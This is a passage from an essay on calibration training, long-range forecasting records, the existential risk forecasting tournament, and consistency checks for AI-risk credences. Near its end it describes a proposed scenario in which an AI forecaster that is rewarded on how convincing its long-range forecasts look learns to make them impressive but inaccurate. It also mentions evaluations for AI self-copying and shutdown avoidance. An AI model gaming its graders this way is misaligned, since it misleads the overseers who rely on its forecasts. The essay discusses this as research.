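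In the group with feedback, the share of answers inside the intervals rose from 42% to 59% on general knowledge and was about 50% on petroleum engineering. Babadimas and colleagues point out that 50% is still better than 42%, so perhaps half of the gain carried over. But the group without feedback did equally well on the petroleum test, which suggests that none of the gain carried over.

The comparison between groups, normally the better guide, has problems here because 72% of the group without feedback had already learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the other group. The researchers also moved two people into the group without feedback after they failed a quiz on the document. Babadimas and colleagues firmly conclude only that any transfer was far from complete. They suspect that the students didn't recognise the petroleum questions as the same kind of task, although the format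 was identical.

Training has also helped with real forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the harder version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. The evidence is weaker than a simple comparison of randomised groups would provide, because the analysis compared students with similar characteristics.

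The participants whose daily work is most like that of safety researchers may be the 70 intelligence analysts whom Kelly and a colleague tested before and after a commercial calibration course. The analysts' calibration improved overall across interval questions and two-option questions, though the improvement could have differed between the two types. These test questions also don't show whether the analysts' intelligence assessments improved.

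### Hard questions and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and it makes many claims about improved calibration difficult to interpret.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 two-option questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more inhabitants, to three groups. These were 15 people who had taken part in their training study three months to a year earlier, 12 untrained people, and eight experts who had studied or helped to study other people's calibration. The trained people had already seen some or all of the questions during training, but nobody had told them the answers.

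| Group | Correct answers | Average credence minus share correct | Calibration term | Share correct at which the group would be neither over- nor underconfident | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 0.0118 | 78% | 0.37 |
| Trained | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 0.0055 | 63% | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 0.0100 | 58% | 0.60 |

The trained group had the best calibration term months after their last session. Untrained people gave 100% confidence for 22.4% of their answers, and about 85% of those answers were correct. Trained people gave it for only 9.6% of theirs, and about 96% of those were correct. The experts knew about overconfidence and seem to have overcorrected for it.

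However, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that the trained group had been lucky. In the last round of training, its members had answered 67% of the questions correctly, almost the same share as on the later test. Their calibration might have looked much worse on a harder or easier test.

The last column of the table explains why. It shows how far a group's average credence moved when its share of correct answers moved. Someone with a sensitivity of 1 would lower their average credence by 10 points on questions where they got 10 points fewer right. Trained people lowered it by only 3. If s is the sensitivity, P₀ is the share correct at which a person is neither over- nor underconfident, and P is the share they get right on a new set of questions, then their overconfidence on the new set is roughly

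(1 − s)(P₀ − P).

Suppose a researcher has the trained group's sensitivity of 0.30 and practises on questions they get 80% right until their average credence is also 80%. On harder questions, where they get only 55% right, they will be overconfident by 0.7 × 25, or 17.5 points. If they had practised on questions they got 63% right, they would be overconfident by only 5.6 points. They would then be underconfident on easy questions, but that is usually a less harmful mistake for someone whose important questions are hard.

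A researcher whose prediction log is full of easy questions can therefore have a good calibration curve but be poorly prepared for speculative claims. Sorting the log by difficulty would help, as long as the researcher judges difficulty before seeing the answers. If they sort it afterwards, even a perfectly calibrated person will look overconfident on the "hard" questions, because those are the ones the person happened to get wrong. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided this by judging difficulty from the two quantities each question compared. For example, they counted a question about which of two cities had more people as easy if one had many times the population of the other.

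They also thought that ordinary regression could explain part of the effect. Credences are a noisy guide to how easy a question is, so they vary less than hit rates. Nobody had managed to train people to be more sensitive to difficulty. The experts did better than the others. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' later summary of the whole research programme, describes them as no more sensitive than untrained people, but that doesn't fit the figures in the table.

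Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested that people first judge how sure they feel, then ask whether the question looks like one that others often get wrong, and lower their credence if so. This is harder for speculative claims about AI, since there is no record of how often people get them wrong.

### Is overconfidence a stable trait?

If some people are overconfident about everything, a log of their research forecasts should also indicate how overconfident they are about AI risk. Babadimas and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Bornstein and Zickafoose that partly supports this. People's confidence and accuracy were stable across general-knowledge questions and questions about an event they had witnessed. Training on general knowledge also reduced overconfidence about the event, although it didn't improve calibration or discrimination. Participants may have learned to give lower confidence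 ratings without getting better at telling which of their memories were wrong.

The Perceptronics programme looked for types of people who were less overconfident and found only weak differences. People who never said 100% were less overconfident than others in some experiments but not in others. Women were slightly less overconfident than men on one set of questions, but a difference in knowledge accounted for the whole gap.

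The same programme found that forecasting the future is psychologically much like answering questions about the past. In three experiments, people predicted events that would resolve within a month, such as elections and sports matches. Perceptronics compared their credences with earlier answers to general-knowledge questions of similar difficulty and found almost no difference. This suggests that practising with trivia may help people forecast the next month. Evidence on longer forecasts has to come from forecasters' track records.

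### Why long-range forecasts are hard to learn from

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser searched for records of how accurate long-range forecasts had been in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. He found several studies that had graded large collections of old forecasts, and commissioned another on forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

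Many of the old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise, but nobody had collected the numbers needed to check them. Most importantly for calibration, the forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Muehlhauser also usually lacked a simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so he couldn't tell whether the successful ones had been difficult.

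Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's research came closest to what he wanted. The political experts in Tetlock's study made forecasts for between one and 25 years ahead. The 2005 results compared forecasts of one or two years with longer ones, mostly of three to five years, because few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy declined less than he had expected, though people often cite the study as showing that expert accuracy falls towards chance after five years.

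Tetlock and colleagues published further results from the longer forecasts in 2023. These results are rare evidence on forecasts over ten years or more, and most of the 25-year forecasts were due by 2022. But Muehlhauser thought very few of these experts were likely to have had calibration training beforehand, so their record can show how well experts forecast the distant future but provides little evidence on whether practice with short-term questions would have helped them.

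The Good Judgment Project's questions mostly resolved within six months. In its later years, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about 375 days before a question closed, while superforecasters did much better. Superforecasters were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. These figures measure how often people were on the right side of 50%, so they don't show whether credences of 70% or 90% were calibrated. They suggest that the superforecasters' advantage extends to forecasts made at least a year ahead.

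### Accuracy by distance

Hobby forecasters have left a longer record. Charles Dillon (2021) analysed 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The table's third column gives the Brier score the same credences would have received on average if they had been perfectly calibrated. The last column shows how far Dillon would have needed to move every forecast towards 50% to get the best Brier score.

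| Time until the answer | Forecasts | Brier score if calibrated | Actual Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.138 | 0.162 | 10.4% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.139 | 0.162 | 10.4% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.126 | 0.149 | 9.3% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.118 | 0.140 | 8.2% |

Scores get better as the forecasts look further ahead, probably because, as Prieto suspected, people choose easier questions for distant dates.

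Suppose a forecaster scores 0.05 on easy questions and 0.20 on hard ones when forecasting one year ahead, and 0.10 and 0.25 when forecasting five years ahead. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does worse at five years on both kinds of question. If only 20% of the one-year questions are easy, the average score at one year is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.17. If 80% of the five-year questions are easy, the average at five years is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.13. The five-year forecasts look better because more of their questions are easy, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

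*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, uses data from PredictionBook and Metaculus to separate the comparisons that such averages combine. One comparison covers all forecasts, whatever the question. Forecasts made further ahead were slightly less accurate on Metaculus and slightly more accurate on PredictionBook, but both correlations were only about 0.02. Another comparison is between questions that stayed open for a long time and questions that resolved quickly, and those correlations were also close to zero.

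The clearest result came from comparing forecasts on the same question, which rules out differences in question difficulty. Forecasts made closer to when the answer was known were generally more accurate, as one would expect, since more news was available by then. This doesn't show whether people lower their confidence by the right amount when they forecast further ahead.

niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead people can see before their forecasts become no better than chance. Depending on the comparison and the curve, the answers ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years. The data plainly can't support an estimate, and nobody should use them to claim that forecasts about 2050 or 2100 are either useful or useless.

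Dillon's calibration curves show that when people forecast more than a year ahead, events happened less often than they expected at almost every level of credence. Metaculus's combined forecasts showed the same tendency. This problem isn't visible in the overconfidence column. Someone who gives 30% to events that happen 15% of the time overestimates their chance by a factor of two, but that measure treats the person as underconfident because moving the forecasts towards 50% would make them worse.

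Dillon fitted a simple correction to half of the data. For forecasts more than five years ahead, it multiplies the credence by 0.8587 and subtracts 0.1089, which turns 80% into 58% and 30% into 15%. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it turns 80% into 74%. Dillon advised readers not to take these numbers too seriously, partly because the corrected long-range forecasts were still not very well calibrated.

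A person who is calibrated on questions about the next few months may therefore need a different adjustment for questions about the next five years, and they can't work out that adjustment from a short-term log. A tournament that began in 2022 has shown that forecasts about AI may need an adjustment in the opposite direction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) acknowledged that forecasting tournaments seem poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and it's hard to find short-term questions that stand in for long-term outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to collect the right data anyway in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It asked the same people about the next few years and the rest of the century, so that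 researchers could later compare the two sets of forecasts.

The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast individually and in teams, tried to persuade each other, and could earn money for accuracy and good arguments. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

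By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the existential risk forecasting tournament had resolved. They covered AI, clean energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results, including the probabilities participants had given to four AI outcomes that happened.

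| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, the experts would have assigned the full set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four happened because language models improved faster than expected, so together they provide little more evidence than one result would. The evidence therefore favours the experts by something closer to the factor of two to four that separates the groups on each result.

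Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology, and this time the experts were less accurate. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32, but the actual figure was 0.01.

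Dillon's correction would have helped with carbon capture and hurt with AI. If the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is treated as a yes-or-no forecast one to three years ahead, the correction would have lowered it to 29%, even though the result occurred. The experts expected more technological change than superforecasters did in both fields, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. This looks more like a general attitude to technology than a better sense of how much to trust their own judgement.

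Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

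The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each person's accuracy with their long-run beliefs. If accurate forecasters had been much more or much less worried than inaccurate ones, that would have been a reason to move towards their view. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

### What the missing correlation can show

This result concerns whose opinion deserves more weight, not whether anyone is calibrated about extinction. If every participant had exaggerated the risk tenfold, or understated it tenfold, the correlation between accuracy and belief would be the same.

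Even as evidence about whom to trust, it is weak. A score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, and luck shrinks correlations. The usual formula is

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

The reliability of an accuracy score is the expected correlation between scores on two similar sets of questions. If reliability were 0.25 in this tournament (the real figure may be higher or lower) and people's stated risks measured their beliefs perfectly, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. With 169 people, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero extends about 0.15 in each direction, so the tournament could have missed a moderate relationship.

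Participants may also have been too similar in skill. Most had either an excellent forecasting record or years of expertise. If skill varied half as much in the tournament as it does among everyone who offers opinions about AI, a correlation of 0.4 in the wider group would fall to about 0.21 in the tournament. A forecasting record might still help someone choose between a superforecaster and a careless pundit, even if it can't help them choose between two superforecasters.

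A correlation between accuracy and belief can also miss a real difference between accurate and inaccurate forecasters. If the true chance of some disaster is 5%, the accurate forecasters might all say 5%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. Accuracy and belief would then be uncorrelated, even though only the accurate forecasters are right. Researchers could look for this pattern by checking whether estimates are closer together among the most accurate quarter of participants than among the least accurate quarter. Closer agreement wouldn't prove that the accurate participants are right, because it could come from shared assumptions.

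Despite these problems, the result weakens the argument that the superforecasters' low estimates should prevail because superforecasters have proved their accuracy. In this tournament, the experts were about as accurate on short-term questions, and giving more weight to the most accurate individuals would have done little to settle the disagreement about risk.

### How well the three claims hold up

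The best-supported claim is that practice in one area reduces overconfidence in others. Training on general knowledge helped with several other laboratory tasks and perhaps with eyewitness memory. The football study also supports this claim. The gains were modest, and the petroleum study does not settle whether any of the training transferred.

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from machine-learning researchers, who resemble safety researchers more than psychology volunteers do. From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' calibration had improved, while superforecasters kept forecasting too low. Feedback may have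 helped the researchers, though they forecast the same kind of quantity both times. The review describes extending such methods to long-range questions as an open problem.

On Dillon's measure, PredictionBook users who made only one forecast were 47.8% overconfident, while those who made over 100 were 5.6% overconfident. This difference may not be due to practice, because people who are bad at forecasting may give up. When Dillon compared the first and last 50 forecasts of the frequent users, their Brier score had worsened slightly, from 0.153 to 0.156. Other people's scores on the same questions worsened more, so the later questions may have been harder and the frequent users may have improved slightly. Many of their early forecasts also hadn't resolved by the time they made the later ones, so they had little feedback to learn from.

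A safety researcher who practises calibration can reasonably hope to become somewhat less overconfident on questions that resemble the practice questions in format and difficulty. No study has measured how practice affects calibration on speculative claims, and the hard–easy effect suggests that practice on easy questions might help little with such claims.

The evidence that track records show whom to trust is stronger when the new questions are closer to the old ones. Superforecasters kept their lead over ordinary forecasters on questions a year ahead. In the tournament, serious forecasters beat the public on questions up to about three years ahead. For questions further ahead, the tournament found no useful link between accuracy and beliefs about risk, though that null result has weaknesses.

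Forecasting records on AI questions may deserve more weight than overall records. Experts gave higher credences to the four AI results and higher estimates of AI risk. Someone choosing between the groups on the speed of AI progress should probably lean towards the experts. Those results are much weaker evidence about whether fast progress would end in catastrophe.

The experts who took part also weren't a random sample. A reader commenting on the tournament's announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that people willing to spend months on such a project were unusually open to strange ideas. Another reader, quoting the full report, wrote that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. If these readers are right, the experts' higher estimates may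 partly reflect who took part.

None of these studies supports taking speculative credences at face value, and some findings count directly against it. Superforecasters and experts had nearly equal short-term forecasting records, but their median estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of six, so at least one of those medians must be badly wrong.

The estimates also depend heavily on how people are asked for them. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people who gave their answers as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants because experts already had views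 and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That sounds right, but the tournament didn't test it, and even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 1,000.

There is also a theoretical reason why even a perfectly rational person may be miscalibrated on speculative claims. *A subjectivist view of calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems about when someone whose credences obey the laws of probability should expect to be calibrated, which depends heavily on feedback. Suppose a researcher gives 70% to each of ten claims that all depend on whether one safety method works on advanced AI. Either all ten will come true or none will, so the researcher already knows that the share that comes true won't be 70%. If the claims resolved one at a time, the researcher could revise the other nine credences after seeing the first result, but without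 feedback all ten stay at 70%.

Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". This seems too pessimistic for questions whose answers can be checked, since feedback arrives and training reduces errors. But it is a fair warning for a set of related claims about advanced AI, where good calibration would be partly luck.

### The questions that resolve in 2030

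The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute will then be able, for the first time, to compare the same people's accuracy over two or three years with their accuracy over about eight. This will be a much better test of whether track records show whom to trust than comparing people's accuracy with their beliefs. The institute will also be able to see whether people who did well over eight years hold different views about existential risk.

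Noise will still be a problem. If both accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.8 between short-term and medium-term skill would appear as only 0.2. Detecting a measured correlation of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 194 people, but the tournament began with 169. A weak correlation in 2030 would therefore not prove that skill fails to carry over. The researchers could reduce the noise by scoring people on as many resolved questions as possible and adjusting for their difficulty.

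Some of the questions could be very informative if they resolve one way and almost useless if they resolve the other. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times as much probability as the experts did, which is very weak evidence that they forecast better.

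Other questions cover AI's effects on the economy, such as how many people in rich countries work and how much of US output comes from software and information services. These questions bear more directly on the disagreement about advanced AI than benchmark scores do. They may also show whether experts foresaw only that models would do well on tests, or also how much the models would change the economy.

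Researchers will probably learn little from the catastrophe questions in 2030. Most participants thought a catastrophe by then was very unlikely, so if none happens, the result will barely distinguish a forecaster who said 0.1% from one who said 1%. The tournament also has questions for 2050, when researchers can check whether accuracy over eight years predicts accuracy over 28.

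## Checks for claims that cannot yet be scored

A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% may never get a score for that estimate. They can still check whether it is consistent with their other credences and whether it changes over the years as it should. These checks can show that at least one of a person's estimates is wrong, but not that the rest are right. Two people can both pass most of them even if one's estimate is thousands of times the other's.

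### Do the numbers fit together?

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, the chance that two things both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Suppose a researcher answers four questions on different days:

| Question | Credence |
|---|---|
| Will companies build AI systems that outperform people at almost all work by 2070? | 60% |
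| If so, will some of those systems try to gain power that nobody meant them to have? | 40% |
| If both happen, will people fail to stop them, leading to a catastrophe by 2100? | 30% |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | 3% |

The first three answers imply a 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 7.2% chance of a catastrophe by this route. The last answer can't be lower than that, though it can be higher, because AI might cause a catastrophe in some other way. The researcher must therefore raise the 3% or lower at least one of the other answers. Cutting the third from 30% to 12.5% would bring the product down to 3%, but then the chance of a catastrophe by any other route would have to be zero. To decide which answers to change, the researcher has to review their reasons for each.

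Answering on different days matters because anyone who sees all four questions together will probably make the last answer fit the others. The researcher can also list what has to go right. If they think avoiding catastrophe takes four successes, and give each an 85% chance given the ones before it, their answers imply a 52% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a 48% chance of catastrophe. Someone who gets 7.2% from one list and 48% from the other has learned that their estimate depends mostly on how they split up the question.

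Another law of probability requires a person's credence to equal the average of the credences they would hold after each possible answer to some other question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If the researcher gives a 50% chance to a serious AI accident by 2030, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 12% after such an accident and 6% without one, they should put it at 9% now.

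Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether coherent forecasters are also accurate, using AI models instead of people. They asked each model for forecasts on groups of logically related questions, then compared its incoherence with its Brier score on questions that resolved within months. By one of their two measures of incoherence, breaking the multiplication rule correlated with a worse Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Breaking the averaging rule was much less predictive, with correlations of 0.20 and −0.11 by the same measure.

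Part of the link exists because stronger models are better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted one model's forecasts to fit particular rules. The forecasts became more coherent by those rules, but did not reliably become more coherent by other rules or more accurate. Inconsistent forecasts therefore give a researcher a reason to think harder about the question, but the researcher is unlikely to gain much accuracy by only adjusting the numbers until they multiply correctly.

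Some rules are also easy to satisfy. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything obeys the averaging rule and the rule that a claim and its opposite must add up to 100%. This forecaster does break the multiplication rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But no rule can settle a disagreement between two coherent people. One researcher might give the three steps in the table 90%, 80% and 70%, for a product of about 50%, while another gives them 10%, 5% and 1%, for a product of 0.005%, and both can be coherent.

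### Expecting to change one's mind

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith applies the averaging rule to a person's own future beliefs. If someone updates rationally, the credences they might hold next year, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one, must average out to the credence they hold today. A person who expects to be more worried on average should therefore be more worried already. Carlsmith had noticed that many people became much more worried about AI whenever a better model came out, which makes sense only if the model surprised them.

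Carlsmith gives the example of someone who thinks a future model has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their credence today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the model may seem remote today, and the person may say 10% because they don't yet feel afraid.

He thinks he made this mistake himself. His report on power-seeking AI gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together, these imply he would put the risk at only about 8% once such systems existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If he had expected to say 20%, for instance, his overall figure should have been at least 13%.

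The rule constrains only the average change, and the direction is often predictable. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a boat heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign will tell them so a mile before the place where it would be. The passengers should think it 80% likely that their estimate will soon rise to 10%. They can't raise it now, because there is also a 20% chance that it will fall to zero. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe can expect to become slightly more worried as it gets closer.

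The rule does limit how likely a large rise can be. If someone at 1% had more than a one in ten chance of reaching 10%, those cases alone would bring their average future credence above 1%. In general, the chance that a credence will grow by a factor of x can't exceed 1/x. Carlsmith mentions a philosopher who put the risk at one in five million. Anyone with that credence must be at least 99.99% sure that no evidence will ever bring them to 0.2%. Likewise, people who are almost certain of catastrophe must be almost certain that they will never become hopeful.

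Researchers can use this check by asking what would make them more worried, how likely that is, and what they would then believe. However, the check assumes that their later beliefs will be better than their present ones. Someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but has no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more evidence by then. A researcher who expects to become more worried only because they are joining a more worried team might reasonably not trust their future self more.

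He also warns against keeping an old estimate just to stay consistent. He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it, and suggests that in such cases it may be best to "just say oops". Passing this check doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, because a sceptic who is certain that nothing will ever worry them would pass it whatever the real risk is.

### Moving too much

If a researcher records their credence in the same speculative claim every year, the record can show signs of poor updating long before the claim resolves. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) designed a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. It compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a credence, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, meaning someone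 who updates exactly as the laws of probability require, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This means that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting more certain.

Suppose a researcher's yearly credences in an AI catastrophe are 10%, 30%, 15% and 40%.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
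| 10% to 30% | 0.0400 | −0.1200 | 0.1600 |
| 30% to 15% | 0.0225 | 0.0825 | −0.0600 |
| 15% to 40% | 0.0625 | −0.1125 | 0.1750 |
| Total | 0.1250 | −0.1500 | 0.2750 |

The researcher has moved by 0.125 while becoming less certain, so the excess is 0.125 − (−0.15) = 0.275. A Bayesian's excess would average zero. To see why, take a single change from p to p′. The excess is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

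A Bayesian whose credence is p today expects p′ to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The excess is positive when a credence moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away, so a person fails the test if their credences drift in either direction more than they should.

One series proves very little, because the evidence may really have pointed that way. A Bayesian at 10% has up to a one in four chance of reaching 40%. In a 2019 working-paper version, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a Bayesian's total movement from 10% until the claim resolves averages 0.09 and exceeds 1.64 less than 5% of the time. The researcher's movement so far is 0.125, and a final jump from 40% to 100% would bring it to only 0.485, well below the 1.64 cutoff. That cutoff is deliberately cautious, but the record would be weak evidence even with a lower one.

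The researcher therefore needs to combine many series. As a rule of thumb from simulations, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before using an ordinary statistical test on the average excess. At 0.125 per series, that takes 24. The series also have to be unrelated, which rules out 24 credences about AI that could all rise with one impressive model. The researcher could add forecasts about elections, medicine or the economy, but would then have to assume that they update on those subjects in the same way as they do on AI.

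Some evidence supports that assumption. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to data from the Good Judgment Project, in which more than 3,400 volunteers forecast world politics. On average, the volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Volunteers who moved their forecasts a lot on one event also tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable habit, though all the events were geopolitical.

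Excess movement can come from forgetting old evidence. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people who gave their earlier evidence 85% of its proper weight moved 66% too much. Those who gave each new piece of evidence 15% too much weight moved only 16% too much. Another possible cause is frequent minor news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A safety researcher might therefore move too much in response to daily headlines and too little after a major result. The two errors could cancel in the total, so calculating the excess separately for quiet and eventful months can help detect them.

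Changes in mood also add movement. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the case for catastrophe seems oddly specific. If a researcher's stated credence varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, this adds an average of 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the movement from each change. Over twelve monthly changes it adds 0.06, two-thirds of the total movement a Bayesian starting at 10% would expect before the claim resolved. Recording the average of several days' answers would remove much of this noise.

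A researcher who says 10% every year for thirty years passes the test, because their credence never moved and their uncertainty never fell. So does someone who updates perfectly within a mistaken theory of AI, or who never notices an important piece of evidence. A well-calibrated person can also fail. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence but interprets that piece correctly. This person's credence keeps swinging, but they never become more certain.

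### Indicators that resolve sooner

A researcher can test part of a speculative view against real events by saying in advance which events would change it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find such events through an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 participants sceptical of AI risk were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned about it were all experts suggested by Open Philanthropy staff and other members of the effective altruism community.

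The participants read background material, debated and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they heard were not what changed their minds.

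One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted to see such abilities demonstrated before they took theoretical arguments seriously. Several more years of progress without them would reassure the concerned group. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the gap between the groups, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about 1 point.

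The averaging rule helps explain why good questions are hard to find. Each group's present credence is the probability-weighted average of what it would believe after a yes and after a no. If both groups gave the yes the same chance, neither would expect the gap to shrink, however strongly they would react to the answer. A question can be expected to bring them together only if they disagree about how likely a yes is and would change their views based on the answer. Sceptics also have difficulty narrowing the gap because it is measured in percentage points. A sceptic whose estimate rises tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, closes only about one point of it.

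Most of the disagreement seems to be about later events. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Even someone who predicted the next few years of AI progress perfectly might not know which group was right about 2100.

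A single researcher can use the same method. Suppose they put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and give a 30% chance that an evaluator will report these dangerous abilities by 2030. They write down that they would move to 17% after such a report and to 7% without one, which averages to 10% when weighted by the 30%. In 2030, they can compute a Brier score for the 30%. They can't score the 17% or the 7%, but they can check whether they moved as planned. If the report appears and they stay at 10% because "it was only a laboratory test", they need to explain why they hadn't thought of that before. They may have a good explanation, since the report could contain details that nobody expected. But a researcher who finds an excuse every time probably didn't believe the conditional credences they wrote down.

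Indicators are better when other people's opinions can't settle them. Both groups in the collaboration thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. Peers may have good reasons for doing so, but a researcher who waits for colleagues to change their minds first could end up in a group where everyone is waiting. Researchers with several indicators also need to say what they would believe if more than one came true. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how their questions were correlated, so they don't know how participants would respond to combinations of results.

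### Forecasting one's own forecasts

Forecasters can also break a long wait into short ones by predicting what they will believe at the next step. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, published by Redwood Research in 2026, proposes a version of this for AI forecasters. Arun imagines an AI model that cares only about rewards it will receive soon after answering. Its developers can check forecasts that resolve within a month, so the model makes those carefully. Longer-range forecasts take too long to resolve, so the developers grade them on how convincing they look, and the model learns to make them impressive but inaccurate.

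Under the proposal, developers who want a forecast in August of an election on 7 November would use a chain:

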